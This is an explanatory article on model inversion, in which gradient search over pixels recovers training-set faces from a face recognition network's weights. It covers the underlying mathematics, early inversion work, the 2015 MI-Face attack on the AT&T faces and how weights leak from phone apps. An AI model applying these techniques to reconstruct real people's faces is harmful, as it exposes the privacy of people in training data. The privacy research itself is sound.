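# Recovering faces from a facial recognition network by gradient-based input optimisation

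## Face recognition networks, gradients and access to the weights

Model inversion uses a trained machine learning model to infer what its training inputs, or the inputs of one class, looked like. In face recognition, each class is a person. An attacker who has a copy of a face recognition network (the target network) can start from a blank or random image and gradually change its pixels until the network assigns the image to a chosen person (the target person) with high confidence. The final image is called the reconstruction, and on small networks it can be a recognisable face. Privacy researchers study model inversion because an organisation may publish a network, or ship it inside a product, while keeping the training photographs private.

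### From pixels to confidences

A face recognition network takes an image as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and passes it through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, and a colour image of the same size is three such lists. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer returns one raw score, called a logit, for each person the network was trained to recognise.

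VGG-Face, which Oxford University's Visual Geometry Group released publicly, is a typical example. According to *VGG16*, a documentation page from the Swiss research institute Idiap, it has almost 135 million trainable parameters in thirteen convolution and pooling layers and three final fully connected layers. Its training set covers 2,622 celebrities, according to *VGG & VGG2*, a dataset page at the University of Central Florida, so the network outputs 2,622 logits for each photograph.

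Logits have no fixed scale, so a further step, softmax, turns them into probabilities. If S_c is the logit for person c, the confidence for that person is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

where the sum runs over everyone the network knows. Suppose it knows three people and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The confidences are then about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Now leave the first logit at 2 and push the other two down to −1 and −2. The first person's confidence jumps to 94 per cent, although the image matches that person no better than before.

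Confidence is relative because the probabilities across the known people must add up to one, even for a picture of a teapot. A confidence of 99 per cent means that one logit is far above the rest, but the image may not look like that person, or like a face at all. This causes much of the trouble with the attack.

Many deployed systems return a template, a vector that they use to compare faces, instead of names or confidences.

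### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training starts with labelled photographs and a network whose weights are more or less random. The training program measures how wrong the outputs are, works out how that error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The photographs stay as they are. Inversion runs the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the weights stay as they are and the image moves. In symbols, with x for the image, w for the weights, η for the size of a step and L for the quantity to reduce,

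$$\text{training: } w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \qquad\qquad \text{inversion: } x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

In training, L is the error over the photographs. In inversion, it is the inversion loss, which is low when the network gives the target person a high confidence. Both gradients come from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Training needs only the gradient for the weights, but inversion continues the calculation back to the pixels to get the input gradient, a list of numbers, one per pixel, that gives how much a score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If a logit were just a weighted sum of the pixels, its input gradient would be the list of weights. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient is accurate only near the current image and the attacker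 has to recompute it after every step.

A network relates an input, a set of weights and an output. In *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, Ronald Williams (1986), then at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out in a small table that anyone who has two of these can solve for the third. Running the network forward computes the output from the input and weights, learning finds the weights from the input and output, and inversion finds an input from the output and weights.

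In the face version, the attacker wants an image that shows what the target person looks like. The usual assumptions are that the attacker has the weights, knows which output belongs to the target person, by name or by some other label, and has none of the training photographs. The label is often easy to find. In the VGG-Face dataset, each celebrity's images are listed in a text file named after that celebrity. But a door-entry system might label people only by staff number, in which case the attacker could get a face and not know whose it is.

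The attacker also needs to know how images must be cropped and scaled for the network, a practical requirement that papers tend to pass over. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models*, the download page of a software library that distributes VGG-Face, warns that even small differences in this preprocessing can have a noticeable effect. The information normally comes with the model, so this is rarely much of an obstacle.

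### Who holds the weights

An attacker with white-box access has the network's structure and weights, and so can compute exact gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. They can still estimate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the change in confidence, but for the 10,000-pixel image above, a single step takes about 10,000 queries.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and calls an attacker who has the weights but not the training data "gray-box". Face inversion researchers generally call the second case white-box too. NIST also regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they use interfaces that are open to ordinary users. That is a reasonable default when a network's weights are kept private on a company's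 server, but the weights of many face recognition networks are not.

Some face recognition networks are public. Anyone can download VGG-Face from MatConvNet's page, including its last layer, and use it to classify people. According to the same page, removing the last layer makes the network output a template of about 4,000 numbers. The complete network is the ideal target for the plain form of the attack because it has one output per named person.

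Other networks are stored on people's phones. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the device. In 602 of these, or 41 per cent, the model files were not encrypted. A phone has to decrypt a protected model before running it, so the team ran the apps on its own phone and looked for the decrypted model in memory. By its count, this deliberately simple technique worked for 66 per cent of the apps with protected models. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, and face recognition was among their main uses.

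A much larger case came up in June 2026. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, found three face models, totalling about 100 megabytes, in the Android app for Meta's smart glasses. Buchodi, who writes a security blog, called the app's own recognition code directly with a test photograph. The code found the face, turned it into a template of 2,048 numbers, searched a local index and displayed a notification that it had recognised a person. Buchodi found no evidence that the feature was active for ordinary users. WIRED magazine reported on the same code, and Android Authority's summary of that report noted that the app had more than 50 million downloads. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's story, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The update could not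 remove any copies that people had already made.

The Meta case shows how widely weights can spread, but it is a weaker example of exposure to this attack. A network that returns templates has no output for a named person, so an attacker has no confidence score to maximise and needs a different objective.

Insiders and thieves can also obtain the weights. Anyone who trains, stores or installs a network can copy the file, but there seems to be no public case of an employee or an outside thief taking a face recogniser's weights to recover faces. Sun and colleagues showed that stealing a network from a phone is easy, and argued that attackers have strong motives to do so because it saves licence fees and development costs and helps them find inputs that fool the system. The three kinds of damage they set out to estimate did not include loss of privacy for the people in the training data. White-box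 access to face networks is therefore common, but its use for inversion outside research is undocumented.

### Inversion before 2015

For most of its history, the method had nothing to do with privacy. Williams trained a tiny network to pronounce seven three-letter words (*can*, *car*, *con*, *wan*, *war*, *was*, *won*), then ran it backwards to see whether it could spell. The network had input units for the letters and nine output units for the sounds. He froze the weights, set the unknown letter units to a neutral value, typically 0.1, chose a target sound, and used backpropagation to adjust the unknown letters, usually for about 50 rounds. When the first and last letters were fixed as *c* and *r* and the target was the vowel sound of *car*, the network filled in an *a*. With *c* and *n* fixed and the same target, it filled in an *o*.

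Williams used a small network and easy problems, and left open whether the method would work on a much larger network. He also noted that inversion is generally underdetermined because the desired output does not determine a unique input, so one has to settle for something like the solution nearest to a given starting point.

Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the same procedure and stated that the inversion is not unique and that the answer depends on where the search starts. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit Williams with the first version and describe Linden and Kindermann's as an independent rediscovery. They also explain the ambiguity. A trained network maps many different inputs to the same output, as it should, since every photograph of a person ought to lead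 to the same name. In general, infinitely many inputs produce a given output, so inverting the network has no single answer. Lu and colleagues called the results of the gradient method "random inversions" because the results depend mainly on the starting point, which is usually random.

This is the central difficulty for faces too, and it was documented more than 25 years before anyone published a recovered face. A network trained to recognise 100 people reduces 10,000 pixel values to 100 logits. An enormous number of images meet any target set for those logits, and the target itself does not favour images that look like a person.

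The step to modern image networks came with Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They had a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and wanted to see what it had learned about each one. Building on a method that Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had published in 2009, they looked for the image I that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

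The first term is the logit for category c. The second penalises large pixel values, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The search began from an image of zeros. Training had subtracted the average training image from every picture, so they added it back at the end. The resulting pictures of the categories were understandable and often showed several aspects of the object's appearance in one frame.

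Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the confidence because, as the three-person example above shows, the search can raise a confidence by lowering the logits of the other classes. They also tried maximising the confidence, but the pictures were less clear. They stressed that such a picture depicts what the network has learned about a class and is not specific to any particular image. This is harmless when the class is a breed of dog, but if the class is a single person, the picture may be a likeness of that person.

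The name "model inversion" comes from medicine. Warfarin is a drug against blood clots whose correct dose varies as much as tenfold between patients, partly for genetic reasons. Researchers had published formulas that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and two genes. The patient records behind such formulas are usually confidential. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone with the formula could infer a patient's genes. Their attacker has black-box access to a linear model, knows the patient's actual stable dose and some background facts, such as age and race, and knows how common each characteristic is in the data. The attacker runs every possible patient record that fits the known facts through the model, then weights each record by how common its characteristics are and how closely the predicted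 dose matches the real one. The attacker guesses the genetic variant with the largest total weight.

The guess was right up to 58 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for someone who knew only how common the variants were. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 points better than the attack. It is debatable how much of this is a leak, because dose and genes are linked in everybody, and a good dosing formula will reveal something about patients who were never in the study. The attack was also about 4 per cent more accurate on patients in the training data than on others. This smaller figure is more telling because it concerns the training records themselves. It is closely related to membership inference, a separate attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set.

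Fredrikson and colleagues also tried to prevent the attack with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single patient's record can change the published model by much. Enough noise stopped the attack, but in simulated clinical trials it also worsened the dosing, raising the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary fixed-dose practice.

The warfarin attack concentrated on a gene that comes in three combinations, so it could try them all and did not use a gradient. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition. Nobody can try every possible image, so they used the gradient instead.

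## How the gradient turns a blank or random image into a face

The attack is one short loop. The attacker repeats it until the target person's confidence is high enough or stops rising.

### One iteration

Each round starts with a forward pass. The attacker runs the current image x through the network and gets a logit and a confidence for every person. The inversion loss reduces these outputs to a single number. A common choice is cross-entropy,

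$$L = -\log P_c$$

where P_c is the target person's confidence. This loss is 0 when the confidence is 1 and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0.

Next comes the backward pass. Suppose the network has K layers. Layer k multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W_k, adds a list of constants b_k (the biases) and applies a simple rule φ. The first input is the image, and the last layer skips φ and returns the logits S:

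$$a_k = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad h_k = \varphi(a_k), \qquad h_0 = x, \qquad a_K = S$$

Let δ_k be the list of numbers that gives how much the loss changes when each entry of a_k changes slightly. The chain rule gives these lists one after another, starting from the last layer:

$$\delta_K = P - e_c, \qquad \delta_k = \varphi'(a_k) \odot \left(W_{k+1}^{\top}\, \delta_{k+1}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W_1^{\top}\, \delta_1$$

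Here P is the list of all confidences, e_c has a 1 for the target person and a 0 for everyone else, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The calculation starts from the error, which is the confidences the network gave minus the ones the attacker wants. During training, backpropagation stops at δ_1, but inversion also multiplies δ_1 by the transpose of W_1 to get the gradient for the pixels.

The backward pass depends on the image because φ′ does. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero, φ′ is 1 where the number was positive and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient passes only through the units that were active in the forward pass. Many image networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Simonyan and colleagues explain that the gradient goes back only to the position that supplied that number. Changing the image can switch units on or off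 and change which positions hold the largest numbers, so the gradient changes with it.

Finally, the attacker takes a step of size η against the gradient and clips the result:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Clipping sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Without it, the search would reach values that no photograph can have.

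The loop has changed little in thirty years. The University of Stuttgart's *The Algorithm* (1995), a page in a neural network simulator's manual, describes a similar loop. The simulator uses squared error and stops once the outputs are within a set distance of the desired ones.

### The gradient in a network with one layer

The simplest face recogniser, softmax regression, has no hidden layers. It gives each person j a vector w_j with one weight per pixel, computes the logit S_j = w_j · x + b_j from the image x, and applies softmax to the logits. Its input gradient is simple enough to work out by hand.

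The logarithm of the confidence splits into two terms:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_j \exp(S_j)$$

The gradient of the first term is w_c. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log \sum_j \exp(S_j) = \frac{\sum_j \exp(S_j)\, w_j}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = \sum_j P_j\, w_j$$

so that

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = w_c - \sum_j P_j\, w_j$$

The gradient is the target person's weights minus the average of everybody's weights, with each person counted in proportion to their current confidence. The biases affect it only through the confidences. Since the confidences add up to one, it can also be written as

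$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \sum_{j \neq c} P_j\, (w_c - w_j)$$

This version shows that each step moves the image towards the target person's weights and away from those of the other people, mostly the ones with the highest current probabilities. The search slows down because the factors P_j in the sum add up to 1 − P_c, so the gradient approaches zero as P_c, the network's confidence in the target person, approaches 1.

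### A four-pixel example

Take a network that knows three people, A, B and C, and looks at images of four pixels. All the biases are zero and the weights are

$$w_A = (2, -1, 0, 1), \qquad w_B = (-1, 2, 1, 0), \qquad w_C = (0, 0, 1, -1)$$

The attacker wants to recover A's face, starting from a black image and using a step size of 0.3 on log P_A. For the black image, all three logits are 0, so each confidence is one third. The average of the three weight lists is (0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0), and subtracting it from A's weights gives the gradient, (1.67, −1.33, −0.67, 1). Multiplying by 0.3 gives (0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3). The two negative values are darker than black, so clipping sets them to 0 and leaves (0.5, 0, 0, 0.3).

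For this new image the logits are 1.3, −0.5 and −0.3, and the confidence in A has risen from 0.33 to 0.73. A now has most of the weight in the average, so the next gradient, (0.66, −0.51, −0.27, 0.42), is much smaller.

| Steps taken | Image | Logits for A, B, C | Confidence in A | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2.45 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0, 0, 0.30) | 1.30, −0.50, −0.30 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
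| 2 | (0.70, 0, 0, 0.42) | 1.82, −0.70, −0.42 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The first step raises confidence by 40 percentage points and the second by 11. From the first row to the last, the gradient's length falls by about three quarters, almost exactly in proportion to 1 − P_A.

After two steps, the first pixel is brighter than the fourth, roughly in proportion to their weights of 2 and 1. This difference disappears if the attacker continues, because the search settles only at (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pixels are fully white and the confidence is 0.96. A long run on a one-layer network therefore produces an almost purely black-and-white image. The greys that make a picture look like a photograph remain only if the attacker stops early.

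### Why the result can look like a face

Any face that appears must come from the model's weights, because nothing else in the optimisation loop favours faces. In softmax regression, those weights are combinations of the training photographs.

Suppose training starts with all weights at zero and processes the photographs one at a time. The error for each photograph is again the confidences minus the right answer, and the gradient for w_c is person c's entry in that error multiplied by the photograph itself. So every training step adds some multiple of a photograph to w_c. After T steps,

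$$w_c = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(y_{t,c} - P_{t,c}\right) x_t$$

where x_t is the photograph used at step t, P_{t,c} is the confidence it received for person c, and y_{t,c} is 1 if it shows person c and 0 if it shows somebody else. Photographs of person c enter with a positive sign and everyone else's with a negative one.

The general form of this result dates from the 1960s. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state it for any linear layer trained by gradient descent: the final weights are the initial weights plus a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by an error signal. Random initial weights remain in the sum as noise. Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, reduces the contributions of photographs seen earlier in training but does not change their signs.

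The first training step shows what kind of picture this makes. Suppose the network has to learn 40 people, with the same number of photographs of each, and takes its first step on the whole set at once. Every confidence is 1/40, so each photograph of person c counts 39/40 and each photograph of anyone else counts −1/40. The sum comes out proportional to

$$\bar{x}_c - \bar{x}$$

which is the average photograph of person c minus the average photograph of everybody. Whatever all 40 people share cancels out. A heavy brow, an unusual hairline or a pair of glasses remains, and so does a dark curtain if only this person was photographed in front of one. The result can still look like a face because people's eyes, noses and jaws differ slightly in position and shade, and these differences leave outlines behind.

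Later steps move w_c away from this simple difference. A photograph of person c that already gets a confidence of 0.95 is scaled by only 0.05 when it is added, while one that the network gets wrong is added almost in full. The photographs subtracted most strongly are those of people the network mistakes for person c. The weights therefore come to reflect how person c differs from their lookalikes.

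The attack reproduces this picture almost directly. If training starts from zero weights, the weight lists of all the people add up to zero, because every photograph's multipliers add up to zero. If the biases are also equal, a black image gives every person the same confidence, so the average in the gradient formula is zero and the first step draws w_c itself. The weights in the four-pixel example do not add up to zero, so the first step there draws something slightly different. Anyone who has the weights of such a network could skip the search and display w_c as an image.

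Hidden layers weaken the link between the input gradient and any one person's photographs. The result in *The Dual Form* still applies to the first layer, whose inputs are the photographs, so the input gradient of a fully connected network is built from sums of training photographs. But no first-layer unit belongs to a particular person, so each sum mixes photographs of many people. The gradient also contains noise from the first layer's random initial weights, which are needed because units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would stay identical throughout training. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the classic gradient method as effective only for linear models and shallow networks.

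### Where to start

Most implementations start from an all-zero image. This is the default in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *Model Inversion MIFace*, though the user can supply any other image. Starting from zeros gives the same result every time, and everything in the picture comes from the network.

Starting from black has a drawback, though, because the search can only brighten pixels. If person A has darker hair than most people, the weights for the hair pixels are negative, and clipping discards their effect. In the four-pixel example, the second and third pixels both stay at 0, even though the second has a much stronger influence than the third. One step of the same size from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), leads to (0.97, 0.07, 0.33, 0.72). The confidence is then 0.91, and the image shows that the second pixel should be very dark and the third only somewhat dark.

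What an all-zero image represents also depends on the network. In Simonyan and colleagues' work, it represented the average training image, so their search could darken pixels as well as brighten them.

Starting from noise gives a different picture each time. In a one-layer network, most of the noise stays. The gradient is a combination of the differences w_c − w_j, and with 40 people there are only 39 of these. An image of 10,000 pixels can vary in 10,000 independent directions, so until pixels start hitting the limits of 0 and 1, the search leaves more than 99 per cent of the noise untouched (measured by squared length). Removing this noise would not change the confidences either. As Irie and colleagues note, the learned part of a linear layer contributes nothing to the output for an input that is orthogonal to all the training inputs. A face recovered this way is therefore grainy all over,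 and the attacker has to keep the starting noise faint or filter it out afterwards.

In deeper networks, the noise also affects which image the search produces. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran the search on a network trained on everyday objects. They started from the average training image plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Different draws of this nearly invisible noise led to visibly different final images for the same class. An attacker can therefore collect several candidates, but no single one of them is *the* face stored in the network.

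Starting from an average face, which the attacker can make from public photographs, restores the shared features that training cancelled out. If w_c is roughly the target person's average photograph minus everyone's average, then adding the right amount of w_c to everyone's average gives the target person's average photograph. The attacker does not know the right amount, and too many steps exaggerate the person's features into a caricature. Still, this start should give the most natural-looking result on a one-layer network. It also makes the result harder to judge, because the image was already a face before the attack began, so only changes from the starting image can be evidence of a leak.

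### Logit or confidence

The attacker also has to choose what to maximise. The main options for a one-layer network compare as follows, where w̄ is the confidence-weighted average of all the weight lists.

| Quantity to maximise | Input gradient | At low confidence | Near full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, S_c | w_c | full size | full size |
| Logarithm of the confidence, log P_c | w_c − w̄ | full size | shrinks to zero |
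| Confidence, P_c | P_c (w_c − w̄) | very small | shrinks to zero |

The logit is the fastest of the three in the four-pixel example. With the same step of 0.3, the confidence in A reaches 0.78 after one round and 0.94 after two. After four rounds, the image is (1, 0, 0, 1).

The two objectives also produce different images. Person A has a weight of 0 on the third pixel, so a search on the logit leaves it unchanged. B and C both have a weight of 1 there, so a search on the confidence darkens it to lower their logits. The image from a confidence search is therefore partly a negative of the other people. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit for this reason. With their penalty on large pixel values, and ignoring clipping, the best image for a one-layer network is exactly w_c/(2λ), a scaled copy of the target person's weights.

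Maximising the logit can also go wrong in a deep network, because the logit is the product of w_c and the last hidden layer's output h. The search can raise it by making h larger overall, without making h more like the one that a photograph of the person produces. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, therefore maximise the logit while holding h close to a typical value, which they estimate from public images. They argue that cross-entropy suits classification, which only has to tell Simon from Peter and David, but that inversion needs an image close to Simon's own photographs. On one face network, switching to their objective raised the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the target person from 31 to 79 per cent for an older attack, and from 81 to 92 per cent for a stronger one. Both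 attacks search through a face generator, so the gains may differ in size when the search changes pixels directly.

Other researchers still compare the target with the wrong answers but stop the gradient from fading. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) tests a max-margin loss, which raises the target's logit and penalises the highest logit among the wrong answers. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, use a version of cross-entropy whose target is a confidence of nearly 105 per cent, which the network can never reach, so some gradient always remains. Together with a step ten times larger, this raised the recognised share from 82 to 97 per cent on an undefended network, again with a generator. On another network, they started from an attack whose loss was already designed to avoid fading, and switching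 to ordinary cross-entropy and the larger step raised the share from 49 to 91 per cent, so the step size may matter as much as the objective.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, minimised 1 − P_c, which is the same as maximising the confidence P_c. In theory this is the weakest choice in the table. With 40 people and a blank starting image, the confidence is about 1/40, so the first gradient is about 40 times shorter than the one for log P_c. But on a one-layer network trained from zero weights, all three objectives first move the image along w_c, so a larger step makes up for the shorter gradient.

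## The 2015 attack on a forty-person face recogniser

Fredrikson and colleagues presented their attack in October 2015 at CCS, the ACM's computer security conference. They trained three small networks on photographs of the same 40 people, used a gradient search to reconstruct each person's face, and paid strangers to pick that person out of a line-up using the reconstruction. With the simplest network, the strangers were right about three-quarters of the time.

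### The MI-Face procedure

The search is called MI-Face. The attacker gives it a label, which is the target person's name or number, and four settings: a limit on the number of steps, a step size, and two numbers that decide when to stop early. The first line of the procedure defines the inversion loss,

$$L(x) = 1 - P_c(x) + A(x)$$

where A(x) is an optional term for side information, such as a blurred photograph of the person. In the main experiment the attacker knows only the label, so A is zero and the loss is simply the amount by which the confidence falls short of 1.

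The search starts from an image of zeros and repeats

$$x_i = \text{Process}\left(x_{i-1} - 0.1\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

up to 5,000 times. Process stands for any clean-up the attacker wants to apply after a step, such as removing noise. For two of the three networks it does nothing at all, so the printed procedure does not even clip the pixels. A pixel with a negative weight can fall below black and stay there. Starting from zeros therefore loses no information about dark features, but somebody has to rescale the values afterwards to show them as a picture.

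Two rules can end the search before step 5,000. The first stops it if the new loss is at least as high as all of the previous 100, so a hundred steps without progress trigger the rule but one bad step does not. The second uses a threshold of 0.99. However the search ends, MI-Face returns the image with the lowest loss and the loss itself.

The threshold rule contains a mistake. The printed algorithm stops the search when the loss is at most 0.99. But the confidences for the 40 people average 1/40 for any image, so the loss starts at about 0.975 and a typical search would halt after one step. In the paper's text, the search instead stops when the loss is *at least* 0.99, which would end only searches that had gone badly wrong. Neither version fits the reported average of 5.6 steps for the simplest network. Fredrikson and colleagues almost certainly meant to stop when the *confidence* reached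 0.99, which is a loss of 0.01.

The mistake matters to anyone who repeats the experiment. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses the same threshold, window and step size by default, but allows 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. Its documentation describes 0.99 as a threshold for the stopping criterion but doesn't specify whether it applies to the loss or the confidence. Users can detect the problem by checking how many steps a search takes, because one that stops after the first step has probably hit the misprinted rule.

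### Forty people, three networks

The photographs come from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Database of Faces* (2002), formerly called the ORL database. The laboratory took ten pictures of each of 40 people between April 1992 and April 1994. Each picture is 92 by 112 pixels, or 10,304 in total, with 256 levels of grey. Everyone is upright and facing the camera in front of a plain dark background. Lighting and expression vary for some people, and some appear both with and without glasses. Fredrikson and colleagues trained on seven pictures of each person (280 in total) and kept the other three (120 in total) for validation.

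The first network was softmax regression, with no hidden layer. The second was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 sigmoid units (a sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1). The third was a stacked denoising autoencoder with hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 sigmoid units. An autoencoder learns to compress its input into a shorter list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. In this network, the compressed list fed into a final softmax layer that identified the person.

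| Network | Weights | Error rate | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0.4 million | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 31 million | 4.2% | 3,096.3 | 1,298.7 seconds |
| Denoising autoencoder | 10.6 million | 3.3% | 4,728.5 | 692.5 seconds |

The error rates look further apart than they are. They correspond to nine, five and four mistakes on the 120 validation photographs.

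On a machine with eight processor cores, one reconstruction took more than 21 minutes for the perceptron and more than 11 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder needed more steps, but each took less time because the search changed 1,000 numbers instead of 10,304 pixels. Its average number of steps was close to the limit of 5,000, so many of its searches probably reached the limit before they settled.

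The softmax search is so short that its raw result must be nearly invisible. To raise a confidence from 1/40 to 0.99, the target person's logit has to gain about 8.3 on the others. Let d be the target person's weights minus the average of the other people's, and suppose it stays roughly constant during the search. Each step moves the image by

$$0.1\,P_c(1-P_c)\,d$$

which is never more than 0.025 d, because P_c(1 − P_c) is at most a quarter. Six steps move the image a distance of at most 0.15‖d‖. The gain in the logit is that distance multiplied by ‖d‖, so

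$$\text{distance} \le \sqrt{0.15 \times 8.3} \approx 1.1$$

This is a typical change of about 0.011 per pixel across 10,304 pixels, or three of the 256 grey levels. If the settings are as printed, the recovered face is too faint to see without stretching the contrast, and the network classifies an image that would look blank to a person with near-certainty.

### Cleaning up the autoencoder's images

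For the autoencoder, Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the first hidden layer's 1,000 outputs rather than over pixels. This was possible because an attacker with white-box access can separate the network's layers. After each gradient step, the Process function decoded those outputs into an image, removed noise, sharpened the result and encoded it again. The noise filter, non-local means, replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings.

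They report that the clean-up removed much of the noise, brought out recognisable features and brought the pixels' relative brightness closer to that of the training photographs. Their example shows the same person with and without this step, and the processed version is clearly closer to the photograph.

An image prior is a constraint that favours natural-looking images during the search. The prior in this attack has two parts, the filters and the autoencoder. The filters favour smooth images with clear edges, which suits photographs of almost anything. The autoencoder favours images that it can rebuild well, and those are images of these 40 people because it learned from the 280 private photographs. The attacker gets the autoencoder with the stolen network, provided the decoding half is included. A finished classifier uses only the encoding half, so its owner could leave the decoder out.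 In some autoencoders, however, the decoder is just the encoder's weights transposed, so anyone with the encoder can rebuild it.

### Why the deeper networks gave worse images

Softmax regression generally gave images with sharp, recognisable features. The perceptron's images showed a faint outline of those features, and those from the autoencoder, the most accurate network, were much blurrier, even with the clean-up. Accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference, because the best and worst error rates were only five validation photographs apart. The structure of the networks explains it better.

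Softmax regression has separate weights for each person. In the perceptron, all 40 people share the 3,000 hidden units, so a face appears only if the parts from other people happen to cancel out.

The noise from the random initial weights is also large here. Training can change a hidden unit's weights only in the directions that the 280 photographs span, which are at most 280 out of 10,304. Without weight decay, the initial noise stays unchanged in the other 10,000 or so directions, and the gradient carries it into the image.

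The sigmoid units also slow the search. At each hidden layer, the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the slopes of the sigmoids, which are at most a quarter and close to zero when a unit's output is near 0 or 1. The loss 1 − P_c already gives a small gradient at low confidence, so the search starts where the loss is almost flat and can need thousands of steps.

The loss is easy to change. Zhang (2021) switched to cross-entropy "for better results" in *MIA*, an unofficial reimplementation of the softmax and perceptron attacks on the same photographs. Zhang left out the noise removal, and the recovered images are slightly noisy.

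The autoencoder's blur probably has a different cause. This version of the attack represents each image as a list of 1,000 numbers, which loses fine detail, and applies a smoothing filter at every one of several thousand steps. This clean-up makes the face recognisable but may also contribute to the blur.

The later paper *The Secret Revealer* counts only attacks on simple models, such as linear and logistic regression, as successes, and describes earlier attempts on neural networks, even simple ones, as unconvincing. Softmax regression is logistic regression with more than two classes, so the 2015 attack on it, which gave the best results, counts as a success. The judgement is harsh for the attacks on the other two models, which had hidden layers, because people could match the recovered images to the right person more often than chance.

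### The line-up

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the reconstructions with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They used each network to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people. Workers saw one reconstruction next to five photographs from the AT&T set, and either picked the one they thought showed the same person or answered that the person was not there. The target person's photograph came from the validation set, so the network had never trained on it. The other faces were chosen at random.

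The target person was in the line-up in 80 per cent of the tasks. In another 10 per cent, a real photograph replaced the reconstruction, to check how well the workers could match faces. The remaining 10 per cent apparently used line-ups without the target person. Each batch ran three times with the same images to see whether different workers agreed.

The researchers accepted only people who had done at least 1,000 earlier jobs with an approval rating of at least 95 per cent, and limited each person to three tasks per experiment. They paid 8 cents a task plus 5 cents for a correct answer, and most answers took less than 40 seconds.

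For softmax regression, workers gave the correct answer 75 per cent of the time, including correct answers of "not present". When the target person was in the line-up, workers identified them up to 87 per cent of the time, depending on whether every answer is counted or only the majority vote of the three workers. Random guessing among the six options would be right 17 per cent of the time. The other two networks did worse than softmax regression, but their results were at least twice as accurate as guessing.

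The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for softmax regression, an average above 80 per cent across all workers. That average may cover only line-ups that included the target person, since the sentence is about picking the target out. The figure for all line-ups together is 75 per cent.

The introduction also gives an accuracy of close to 95 per cent for "skilled" workers, defined as those who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75 per cent of them right. If those tasks were the line-ups themselves, as seems likely, the researchers chose this group for its high scores, which would inflate its accuracy because some of the workers will have been lucky rather than skilled. The 95 per cent is better treated as an upper limit on what a careful attacker could do, and the overall figure of 75 per cent as the result.

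Random line-ups are also fairly easy, because four random people from the AT&T set may differ from the target person in hairline, beard or head shape, and a worker needs only one such clue. Police are supposed to avoid this problem by choosing people who resemble the suspect. A line-up of lookalikes would have tested whether the reconstruction shows the person's face or just one or two striking features.

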